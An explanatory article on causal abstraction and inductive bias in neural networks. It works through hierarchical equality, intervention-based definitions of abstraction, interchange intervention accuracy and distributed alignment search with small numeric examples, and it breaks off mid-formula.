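# Causal abstraction and inductive bias in machine learning

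## Two questions about a trained network

In machine learning, a program gets its rule from examples instead of from a programmer. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another that fits the training data equally well. Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed description of a system and a simpler one. It holds when matched changes to the two descriptions have matching effects. The system is usually a neural network, in which case the detailed description lists every number the network computes from input to output, and the simpler one is an algorithm of a few lines.

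A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it and applies a fixed function to that sum. The result is the unit's activation, which feeds the next layer. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs agree with the examples. This produces a working program that nobody wrote. An engineer can print every weight in it and still not know which algorithm the network computes, or why training arrived at that algorithm when others fit the examples just as well. Causal abstraction is a tool for identifying the algorithm, and inductive bias is the concept that explains why training produced it.

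An introduction to causal abstraction from Stanford AI Lab starts with a network that adds three numbers and never makes a mistake. The network might add the first two numbers, hold the sum and then add the third, or it might do something else. We can't tell which from its correct totals alone.

### The hierarchical equality task

Much of the research on causal abstraction uses a slightly more complex task, hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, the first two forming one pair and the last two another. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. The answer for circle, circle, square, square is "yes". It is also "yes" for circle, square, triangle, circle, because neither pair matches. It is "no" for circle, circle, triangle, square, because only the first pair matches. In symbols, the rule is (a = b) = (c = d), where each inner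 equals sign yields true or false and the outer one compares the two results.

The task comes from psychology, where David Premack introduced a version of it in 1983 (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). Researchers have since given it to children, chimpanzees and other animals. It interests them because solving it requires judging a relation between relations, which some psychologists thought was impossible without symbols. Two-year-olds and chimpanzees succeed, but only after some explicit training with symbols.

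A neural network solver receives each object as a list of numbers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses four objects, each made of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so the network receives sixteen numbers and returns true or false. But three shapes are enough to see the problem.

### Two algorithms with the same outputs

With a circle, a triangle and a square to choose from, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. One way to solve the task, the pairwise algorithm, is to check whether the first pair matches, check whether the second pair matches, and compare the two results. Another, the lookup algorithm, is to store a table with 81 rows, 45 marked yes and 36 marked no, and find the row for the whole input. Both algorithms give the same answer on every input, so no test of outputs on these inputs can distinguish them.

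Researchers compare the algorithms' internal steps by writing each algorithm as a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. The rule is called the variable's mechanism, and the variables it uses are called the variable's parents. Geiger, Harding and Icard write a model as a pair (V, F), where V is the set of variables, each with its range of possible values, and F contains one function for each variable X, from the values of X's parents to a value of X. Input variables have no parents, output variables are not parents of any other variable, and the rest are intermediate variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and then computing each remaining variable after its parents.

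The pairwise algorithm has seven variables. A₁ to A₄ hold the objects. B₁ is "same" if A₁ = A₂ and "different" otherwise, and B₂ compares A₃ and A₄ in the same way. The output C is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

For the lookup algorithm, let D be the table entry for all four objects together and let C copy D. Then add B₁ again, which computes whether the first pair matches but here has no effect on any other variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit of this form. The unused variable makes the two models harder to tell apart, because B₁ has the same value in both on all 81 inputs. An observer therefore couldn't distinguish them even with a perfect recording of B₁.

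We can settle this by intervening on a variable, which means overriding its mechanism, most simply by fixing it to a chosen value, and letting the rest of the model run. The variable then no longer depends on its parents, but everything downstream still depends on it. The result is a counterfactual, the output the model would have produced on the same input if that variable had taken a different value.

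*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) works through an example of the pairwise algorithm in which the input is circle, circle, triangle, square and B₁ is fixed to "different", although the two circles match. The second pair already differs, so both pairs now count as different and the answer flips to yes. In the lookup algorithm, fixing B₁ this way doesn't change C, because C doesn't depend on B₁.

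| Input: circle, circle, triangle, square | Pairwise algorithm | Lookup algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of B₁ in a normal run | same | same |
| Answer in a normal run | no | no |
| Answer with B₁ fixed to "different" | yes | no |

Changing the input cannot distinguish the two algorithms. Any new input that alters B₁ must alter A₁ or A₂, which also changes which row of the table applies, so both algorithms still give the same answers. The experimenter has to intervene directly to create a state that no input would produce, in which the objects match but a variable indicates a mismatch.

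The contrast in the table holds for the plain operation of fixing a variable to a value. But Geiger, Harding and Icard also show that a more elaborate operation on the lookup circuit, which rewrites several mechanisms at once, can reproduce the effect of fixing B₁ in the pairwise algorithm.

### The network as a causal model

A feedforward network, in which each layer depends only on earlier layers, already fits the definition of a causal model. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and a unit's mechanism is its weighted sum together with its fixed function. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, adopts this convention and writes both the proposed algorithm and the network as causal models. An experimenter can therefore intervene on either.

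Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small network for hierarchical equality by hand. It has thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four units each, and one output. The fixed function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Code the circle as 0, the triangle as 1 and the square as 2. The first layer computes

H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

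If the first two objects match, H₁ and H₂ are both 0, and if they differ, one of the two is positive. Their sum is therefore the distance between the first two codes, p = |x₁ − x₂|. In the same way H₃ + H₄ gives q = |x₃ − x₄|. The second layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output is

Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

The network's answer is yes when Y is 0 and no when Y is positive. When both pairs match, p and q are 0 and so is Y. When only one pair matches, say the second, Y is p − 0.99p = 0.01p, which is just above 0. When neither matches, the two subtractions outweigh |p − q| and Y is 0 again. (The minus signs are essential. The matrix as printed has +0.99 in the last layer, which would produce a no whenever both pairs differ, but the equivalent formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for a larger network subtracts.)

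We can repeat the experiment from the table on the network, with circle, circle, triangle, square encoded as 0, 0, 1, 2. The first layer outputs 0, 0, 0, 1, so p = 0, q = 1 and Y = 0.01, which means no. We then fix H₁ and H₂ to 0 and 1, the values they have when the first two objects are a circle and a triangle, and compute the rest of the network as usual. Now p = 1, the sum inside the last ReLU is −1.98, and Y = 0. The answer changes to yes, as it did in the pairwise algorithm when B₁ changed from "same" to "different", with H₁ and H₂ together playing the role of B₁.

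Training does not usually produce such a tidy network. The relation of the first pair may be encoded in a combination of many activations, and finding the right combination is a research problem, though one that has been solved at least for this task. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network that made no errors on training or test data, then searched its first layer for combinations of activations that behave like B₁ and B₂. With the best settings, the network's output under intervention matched the pairwise algorithm's every time. They ran the same search for another algorithm that also solves the task perfectly, but whose only intermediate variable stores the identity of the first object, leaving all the comparisons to the last step. Agreement with this algorithm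 stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance level for a yes-or-no question. These figures come from the interventions that guided the search, not from fresh ones, but the gap between the two algorithms is large.

Researchers say that a network implements an algorithm when the two behave alike under interventions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this match is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description of a network, and shows spurious matches in language models.

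### Why this rule and not another

Suppose training covers 60 of the 81 inputs. Each of the remaining 21 could be labeled yes or no, so 2²¹ complete tables, a little over two million, agree with every training example. Hierarchical equality is one of them. The examples don't favor it over the others, so if a network learns it, the reason must be something in the learner, such as the arrangement of its layers, the way it encodes objects, or the procedure that adjusts its weights. These are all part of the learner's inductive bias.

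Whether the choice helps or hurts depends on the inputs the network receives after training. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. If training picked combinations of circles, triangles and squares at random, a combination the network hasn't seen still comes from this distribution. An input is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. A pentagon is out-of-distribution here because it had no chance of appearing in training.

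Here the pairwise and lookup algorithms finally give different outputs, because the table has no row for a pentagon, while the pairwise algorithm only has to check whether the pentagon matches its neighbour and then runs as before. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a child who solves the task when one pair is shapes and the other is faces. If she uses the pairwise algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also solve the task with shapes and arrows. If she failed, we would conclude that the original test had not tested the general ability we credited her with.

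Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) ran the equivalent test on networks in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*. They trained on one set of objects and tested on an entirely different set, so memorising examples would not help. Networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) needed nearly 100,000 training examples to solve hierarchical equality, while those with two needed somewhat more than 20,000. The researchers then took a network that had learned only to say whether two objects match, and applied it three times: to the first pair, to the second pair, and to the two results. This design beat chance before seeing any examples of the hierarchical task, and was close to perfect within 2,000. The correct rule was the same for all three designs, but they differed in how readily they learned it, which is a difference in inductive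 bias. The researchers acknowledge that much of the third design's advantage came from the hierarchy they had built in by hand.

The encoding of the objects matters at least as much. Suppose each object has its own input unit, which is 1 when the object is present and 0 otherwise. If an object never appears in training, its unit is always 0, so the weights leading out of that unit don't affect any training output and ordinary training never adjusts them. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues agree with earlier critics that such networks cannot extend equality to new objects, but their networks could do so when each object was encoded as a random list of numbers instead.

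The data are consistent with more than one rule, and inductive bias determines which one the network learns. But knowing a learner's general biases is not enough to know which rule a particular network learned. Success on new objects is decent evidence that the network has something better than a lookup table, but more than one algorithm could produce the same outputs. To check the network's internals with causal abstraction, one writes the suspected rule as a causal model, states which activations should represent which variables, and compares the model with the network under intervention. If the network does compute the relation of each pair first, we have reason to expect the right answer on a pentagon before anyone has tried one.

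## When one causal model is an abstraction of another

An algorithm and a network have different variables. To compare them under intervention, we need to know which intervention on one corresponds to which intervention on the other, and what counts as the same result. A system much smaller than a network is enough to see how this works. Suppose two causes, W₁ and W₂, produce two effects:

Z₁ = 3W₁ + 2W₂ and Z₂ = W₁ + 2W₂.

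A simpler model has only the average cause W̄ and the average effect Z̄, with the mechanism Z̄ = 4W̄. If we set W₁ to 1 and W₂ to 3, the effects are 9 and 7, which average 8. The simpler model gives the same answer, because the average cause is 2 and 4 × 2 = 8. If we swap the two values, the effects change to 11 and 5, but they still average 8. Dividing a given total differently between the causes doesn't change the average effect, because one extra unit of either cause adds 4 to the sum of the effects.

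Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, with any number of causes and effects and with random noise. They also introduce exact transformation, the relation that holds between the two models here.

### The exact transformation condition

Geiger, Harding and Icard write the condition without noise:

τ(Run(ℒ_i)) = Run(ℋ_ω(i)), for every low-level intervention i in a chosen set.

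ℒ is the low-level model and ℋ is the high-level model. An intervention on ℒ is written i, such as setting W₁ to 1 and W₂ to 3, and ℒ_i is ℒ after that intervention. Run gives the final values of all a model's variables, which for ℒ_i are 1, 3, 9 and 7. The function τ (tau) translates a complete low-level state into a high-level state, and here it turns those four values into the averages 2 and 8. The function ω (omega) translates interventions, and here it turns i into "set W̄ to 2".

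On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention and run the simple model. Both sides give W̄ = 2 and Z̄ = 8. If the two sides agree for every intervention in the set, we can work out how any of those interventions affects the averages using only the simple model.

Whether the simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one depends on which interventions we allow. If we fix W₁ to 1 and leave W₂ alone, the average cause still depends on W₂, so this intervention has no counterpart in the simple model and we have to exclude it. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their own examples would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions.

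Their example of a failed abstraction comes from medicine. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher cholesterol led to more disease, and others found less. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. A diet that adds LDL and a diet that adds the same amount of HDL are the same intervention at the high level, but they have opposite effects on the heart. No mechanism for total cholesterol can produce both effects. The averages above worked because the two causes had equal effects on the total.

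Rubenstein and colleagues place two further requirements on ω. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart. Otherwise, the high-level model would include manipulations that nobody could carry out on the real system. ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention does everything another does and fixes some further variables too, the same must be true of their translations.

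They justify the order requirement with an example in which X₁ is random, X₂ is always −X₁, and the high-level model has a variable S for their sum. The sum is always 0 when nobody intervenes, but becomes random if we fix X₂ to 0. Suppose S is random in the high-level model when nobody intervenes. Then we could get all the probabilities right by matching "do nothing" at the low level with "fix S to 0" at the high level, and "fix X₂ to 0" with "do nothing". But this would describe an untouched system as a manipulated one. The order requirement excludes this matching because "fix X₂ to 0" adds an intervention to "do nothing", whereas "do nothing" adds none to "fix S to 0".

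### Why Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition

The original definition treats background factors outside the model as random, so an intervention produces a probability distribution over outcomes. The low-level model's distribution, once translated into high-level variables, must equal the high-level model's distribution. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) show that some pairs of models meet this definition even though, intuitively, neither is an abstraction of the other.

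Any two causal models, however unrelated, can be exact transformations of each other if the only intervention allowed on either is doing nothing and the background factors are certain. Each model is then always in one particular state, and τ can send every state of one model to the state that the other is certain to be in. Beckers and Halpern address this problem by requiring that for every distribution over the low-level background factors, some high-level distribution produces a match.

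If ω can be chosen freely, a model can also be an exact transformation of another with different causal links. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model and the two variables are independent in another. We allow only interventions that set X₁ in the copying model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the independent model. If τ leaves states as they are and ω matches "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", and likewise for other values, every allowed intervention has the same result as its match, although X₁ affects X₂ in only one of the models. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a similar example, in which the high-level model remains an exact transformation after one deletes a causal link from it.

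The remedy is to derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention matches a high-level one if translating all the low-level states compatible with it, using τ, gives exactly the states compatible with the high-level one. If no high-level intervention meets this condition, the low-level one has no counterpart. Beckers and Halpern give an example with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level model records only the number of yes votes in each group. Setting all 33 votes in a group matches setting that group's count. But setting a single vote to yes has no match, because the count can still be anything from 1 to 33, so it is neither fixed nor entirely free.

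Beckers and Halpern also require every high-level state to be the translation under τ of at least one low-level state. Without this requirement, someone could add a switch to the high-level model that is on in every translated state, and let the model do anything when the switch is off. They call the relation that satisfies all these requirements τ-abstraction.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) disagrees with the complaint about probabilities. It starts from probabilities instead of deriving them from equations, and argues that in such a framework it makes no sense to define abstraction without them. The disagreement has little bearing on a trained network, because its mechanisms are known functions. But a researcher studying a network has to choose both τ and ω, so the requirements on them matter a great deal.

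### Clusters of variables

Even a τ-abstraction may hold only if we forbid some natural interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe an object above the ground by its velocity v, height h and mass m. The high-level variables are its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. An object of 1 kilogram at a height of 1 metre, moving at 2 metres per second, has energies of 2 and 9.81 joules. If we set the mass to 2 kilograms, both energies double. But with the mass fixed, we can still get any pair of energies by choosing the velocity and height, so the derived ω maps this intervention to doing nothing, which would leave the energies unchanged. The abstraction holds only if every intervention sets all three low-level variables together.

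Mass contributes to both high-level variables, and constructive abstraction, the strictest relation that Beckers and Halpern define, doesn't allow this. Each high-level variable X has its own cluster of low-level variables, Π_X, and a function π_X from the values of that cluster to the values of X. Clusters can't overlap, though some low-level variables may belong to no cluster. The clusters and functions together form an alignment, which determines τ and ω. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction if the exact transformation condition holds for those two maps.

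Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every alignment breaks down into three operations. Marginalisation removes variables and connects their parents directly to their children. Variable merge turns each cluster into a single variable. Value merge treats several values of a variable as one. They illustrate these with a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Its middle layer computes

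Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and its output is half the sum of the three. With inputs 1 and 5 the middle layer holds 0, 4 and 6, and the output is 5.

| Operation | Middle of the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃) |
| Marginalise Y₃ | Y₁, Y₂ | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + x₁ + x₂) |
| Merge Y₁ and Y₂ into one variable | Y* = (Y₁, Y₂) | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + x₁ + x₂) |
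| Merge the values of Y* | Y* = 1 if x₁ > x₂, otherwise 0 | x₁ if Y* = 1, otherwise x₂ |

The final, simple model finds which number is larger and outputs it. For this to work, Y* must be 1 when Y₁ is greater than 0. The paper has "greater than or equal to 0", which is true of every ReLU output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present this model as a constructive abstraction of the network, and it gives the right maximum for every input. But it fails under intervention. With inputs 4 and 1, Y₁ and Y₂ are 3 and 0, so Y* is 1. If we put those two values into a run on 1 and 5, the network outputs ½(3 + 0 + 1 + 5) = 4.5, but the simple model with Y* fixed to 1 outputs x₁, which is 1.

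The value merge causes the failure, because the network uses the size of Y₁ and the merged variable records only whether Y₁ is positive. The model was still faithful just before that step, since setting Y* to the pair (3, 0) gave 4.5, as in the network. Merging values is safe when they have the same effects. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. A model of its behaviour can merge crimson and scarlet, since the bird pecks at both.

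### The XNOR circuit and the ReLU network

The hand-built network for hierarchical equality gives an example of a value merge. If the four objects are binary numbers, the pairwise algorithm is a circuit of three XNOR gates, one each for B₁, B₂ and C. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. Geiger, Harding and Icard claim that this circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network, and the example is small enough to check completely.

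In the alignment, each A corresponds to one network input and takes the same value. B₁ corresponds to the cluster of H₁ and H₂, and is 1 if the two units are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ corresponds to H₃ and H₄ in the same way. C corresponds to the output Y, and is 1 if Y is 0 or less. The four units in the second layer don't correspond to any high-level variable, so we marginalise them.

Everything after the first layer depends only on p = H₁ + H₂ and q = H₃ + H₄, which indicate whether each pair differs, so the sixteen possible binary inputs reduce to four cases. As before, the second layer holds ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

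| p, q | Second layer | Sum before the last ReLU | Y | C from Y | B₁, B₂ | C in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 − 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The network and the circuit agree in every row, so they match when nobody intervenes on the first layer.

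Suppose we intervene on the network by fixing H₁ to 1 and H₂ to 0 on the input 0, 0, 0, 0. The two units are unequal, so the matching intervention on the circuit fixes B₁ to 0. In the network, p is 1 and q is 0, so Y = 0.01, which translates to C = 0. In the circuit, B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1, so C is also 0. On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, the same intervention makes both pairs count as different, and both models output 1, as in the similar test in the previous section.

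We can check the rest together. On binary inputs, (H₁, H₂) can be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Whichever pair an experimenter chooses, p is 0 when B₁ is 1 and 1 when B₁ is 0, and the same goes for q and B₂. So any combination of these interventions leads to one of the four rows in the table, where we have already seen the two models agree.

This argument fails if the experimenter can set both H₁ and H₂ to 1. No input produces that state, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. The two units are equal, so the rule for B₁ would set it to 1, meaning "same". But p is now 2. If the second pair matches, Y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network's answer is 0, while the circuit's answer is 1 because B₁ and B₂ are both 1. The function from the units to B₁ must therefore be undefined at this state. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow for this by requiring only partial functions, which need not cover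 every possible state of a cluster.

Whether the circuit describes the network correctly also depends on the range of inputs. Suppose the objects can be any numbers, and the first pair differs by 200 while the second differs by 1. Both pairs are unequal, so the right answer is 1. The sum before the last ReLU is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and the network answers 0. The circuit describes this network correctly on binary inputs, and on any others where one difference is zero or neither is more than 199 times the other, but not on all numbers.

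### Changing coordinates before clustering

We could find B₁ in the hand-built network because two units encoded it and nothing else. In trained networks, each unit usually carries parts of several pieces of information, as neural network researchers already knew in the 1980s. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on hierarchical equality, the search for clusters of units that match the circuit failed until researchers rotated the hidden layer into new coordinates.

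Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show why a rotation helps with a model of two binary inputs that outputs 1 only when both are 1. Its middle layer stores the inputs, but rotated by 20 degrees:

Y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and Y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

For the input 1, 1 the two units hold 1.28 and 0.60. To find what the output would be if the layer had stored 0 for x₁ but still stored 1 for x₂, we have to change both units, to 0.34 and 0.94. Changing only Y₁ to 0.34 gives a state that decodes to about 0.12 for x₁ and 0.68 for x₂, so both values are wrong and the state matches no input. Neither unit alone represents x₁, and the cluster of both units represents x₁ and x₂ together.

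If we rotate the layer back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂, and the output is 1 when they sum to 2. Each coordinate can now be its own cluster. A rotation is invertible because we can rotate the other way to recover the original activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call this kind of re-expression a bijective translation and prove that it always satisfies the exact transformation condition. For networks, the function that re-expresses a layer is called an alignment map. Distributed alignment search, which the next section covers, is a way to learn one.

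Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two steps. The high-level model is an abstraction-under-translation of the network if we can translate the network into new coordinates so that the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the result. They propose this as a necessary condition for saying that a system implements an algorithm.

### What an intervention algebra guarantees

Fixing one of the new coordinates means computing the activations as usual, rotating them, overwriting one number, and rotating back. Unlike fixing a unit, this doesn't set any of the original units to a constant, because their new values still depend on the input. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) had extended Beckers and Halpern's definitions to interventions that replace a mechanism with another function instead of a constant. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues go further and allow operations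 whose new mechanism depends on the old one.

If we allow every operation of this kind, the word "intervention" loses its meaning. For example, one such operation reverses whatever a binary variable's mechanism outputs, so applying it twice restores the original model. Fixing a variable to a value is different, because fixing it to the same value again changes nothing.

So they restrict attention to intervention algebras, which are sets of operations with the same structure as ordinary interventions. Ordinary interventions obey two laws: interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on a variable completely replaces an earlier one. The operations in an intervention algebra behave exactly like fixing variables in some model, even if those variables don't appear in the original one.

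For example, suppose a model has one variable that holds the number 472, and each operation replaces a single digit. Replacing the tens digit with 0 and the last digit with 9 gives 409 in either order. Replacing the tens digit with 0 and then with 5 gives 452, the same as replacing it with 5 directly. We can therefore treat the digits as separate variables, although the model stores them in one. This is useful for neural networks, where a single unit can carry parts of several high-level variables.

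An intervention algebra guarantees that we can change one high-level variable without disturbing the others, but not that the operations are simple or that the variables are a natural way to describe the system. The lookup circuit from the previous section finds the answer D from all four objects at once and also computes an unused variable B₁. Geiger, Harding and Icard translate it into the pairwise circuit by defining B₂ as 1 when B₁ and D are equal. This works because D records whether the two relations match, so comparing D with one relation gives the other.

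Fixing B₁ to 0 in the translated model must leave B₂ unchanged, so we also have to change D. D now has to output 1 exactly when the last two objects differ, instead of looking up all four. The operations still form an intervention algebra, but it is hard to accept that a lookup table was computing each pair separately all along, because we put much of the pairwise algorithm into the intervention. How much freedom to allow in the translation is a serious problem, because with no limit, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that solves it. The section on what a successful test shows discusses this problem.

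In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) use category theory, the mathematics of how processes fit together, to express exact transformation, constructive abstraction and abstraction in new coordinates as versions of one consistency equation. They also define a stronger relation in which each high-level mechanism must match its own piece of the low-level model, whereas the usual definition only compares the results of running whole models. In the XNOR example, we could compare mechanisms by checking separately that H₁ and H₂ compute B₁ from the first pair and that the later layers compute C from B₁ and B₂. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet the stronger condition.

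### Approximate abstraction

Every relation so far either holds or fails, and one wrong result among a million interventions is enough to make it fail. For trained networks, it's more useful to know how close the match is. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction by measuring the difference between the same two results, τ(Run(ℒ_i)) and Run(ℋ_ω(i)), instead of requiring them to be equal. This requires choosing a measure of distance or similarity between high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, that combines all the comparisons into one number.

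Their example is addition with rounded numbers. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, the high-level model adds two multiples of ten, and τ rounds every number down to the nearest multiple of ten. For 17 and 25, the low-level sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the high-level model receives 10 and 20 and outputs 30, so the error is 10. For 12 and 25, the low-level sum is 37, which rounds down to 30. The high-level model also outputs 30, so the error is 0.

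An error occurs exactly when the last digits add up to ten or more, so that the low-level addition carries a one into the tens. If the first number ends in 1, only a 9 in the second produces a carry. If it ends in 2, an 8 or a 9 does, and so on up to nine possibilities when it ends in 9. So 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits produce a carry. Each carry causes an error of 10, so if all pairs are equally likely, the expected error is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5.

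The number depends heavily on the three choices. An earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues uses the largest error instead of the average, which is 10 here. If we only set the inputs to multiples of ten, the error is 0. If we count how often the two models agree exactly, the result is 55 per cent. Experiments on neural networks usually report this last kind of score, the share of interventions after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

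## Testing a proposed algorithm inside a neural network

To score a network against an algorithm, we need interventions and a prediction for each one, and interchange interventions provide both. Each uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the network on the base, but fix some of its activations to the values they take on the source. We then run the algorithm on the base, with the matching variable fixed to its value on the source, and check whether the two outputs agree.

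The network that adds three numbers might hold the sum of the first two in a variable S. Stanford AI Lab tests this with the base input 1, 3, 5 and the source input 4, 5, 6. In the algorithm, S is 4 on the base and 9 on the source. Replacing the 4 with 9 in the base run gives 9 + 5 = 14, which is not the correct total for either input. If one hidden unit really holds S, copying its value from the source run into the base run must also make the network output 14. Wrong outputs are often informative too. If the network outputs 9, the unit has no effect. If it outputs 12, which is 4 + 3 + 5, the unit probably holds only the first number.

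### From a hypothesis to a score

We first write the hypothesis as a causal model that solves the task, then choose where in the network to look for each intermediate variable. In a small network, this means choosing a layer and some part of its activations. In a language model, text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer has a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, so we also have to choose a token.

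Next we draw many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, we run the algorithm on the source, record the variable's value, and then run the algorithm on the base using the recorded value. The output is our prediction for the network. We then repeat the two runs in the network, substituting the activations matched to the variable. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the prediction.

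A test can also use several sources, for example one for B₁ and another for B₂ in hierarchical equality. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, so testing every combination of a base input and two sources takes 81³ = 531,441 tests. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample of the combinations.

In the hand-built equality network, B₁ had no sensible value when H₁ and H₂ were both 1. No input produces that state, so an interchange intervention that copies both units from one source never creates it. For this reason, several researchers prefer interchange interventions to adding noise or fixing activations to constants, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside language models.

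The pairs also have to separate the variables in the hypothesis. One task in the benchmark is a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object. The hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the right answer among the four choices, then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is third in the base, where the letters are A to D, and first in the source, where they are W to Z. After the swap, the model should answer A if the swapped activations hold the position, and W if they hold the letter. If the source had also used A to D, the answer would have been A in both cases, and the test could not have distinguished the two variables.

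### A wrong alignment that nearly passes

Geiger, Wu and colleagues use a variant of the rotated network from the previous section. It computes AND, which means that it should answer 1 only when both binary inputs are 1, but its 20-degree rotation runs the other way:

H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The network outputs 1 if H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is above 0. The algorithm copies x₁ and x₂ into two intermediate variables, V₁ and V₂, and outputs V₁ AND V₂.

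Suppose we align H₁ with V₁ and choose the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). In the algorithm, V₁ changes to 1 and V₂ is already 1, so the predicted output is 1. The hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base, and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source. Replacing the base's H₁ with the source's gives 0.60 and 0.94. Their sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs 0. If we first rotate the layer back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is x₁. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum minus 1.8 is now 0.08, so the network outputs 1, as predicted.

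Other pairs don't reveal the problem. With the base (1, 0) and the source (0, 1), swapping H₂ gives 0.94 and 0.94. The result is again 0.08, so the network's answer is 1, as the algorithm predicts for V₂, and the test passes even though H₂ is not x₂.

There are sixteen pairs of base and source for each unit, and we can check them all.

| What we swap | Tests passed | Test that fails | Prediction | Network |
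|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁, for V₁ | 15 of 16 | base (0, 1), source (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| H₂, for V₂ | 15 of 16 | base (1, 1), source (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Either rotated-back coordinate | 16 of 16 | none | | |

The wrong alignment has an IIA of 94 per cent, but a network that always answered 0 would score 75 per cent, because the algorithm predicts 0 in twelve of the sixteen tests.

V₂ is 1 in both the base and the source, so swapping H₂ should not change the answer. The answer drops to 0 because H₂ also carries part of x₁. We would have missed this failure if we had run only the tests in which the answer should change, since H₂ passes all of them. A good set of tests therefore includes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged.

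### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network nobody knows the right angle in advance, and the rotation may involve thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from interchange interventions. A common version, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* uses, learns only the part of the rotation that concerns one variable. This is a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. If h is the vector of activations, Rᵀh gives its k coordinates along those directions. The interchange intervention is then

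h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base).

This replaces the base's coordinates along the chosen directions with the source's and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. In the AND network, the right direction for x₁ is (0.94, 0.34). The base (0, 1) has coordinate 0 along it and the source (1, 1) has coordinate 1, so h_new is (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28), as before.

The training loop begins with random directions. At each step, we draw a batch of base and source inputs and let the algorithm label each pair with its predicted output, y*. We run the network with the intervention above and compute the loss

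L(R) = −Σ log p(y*),

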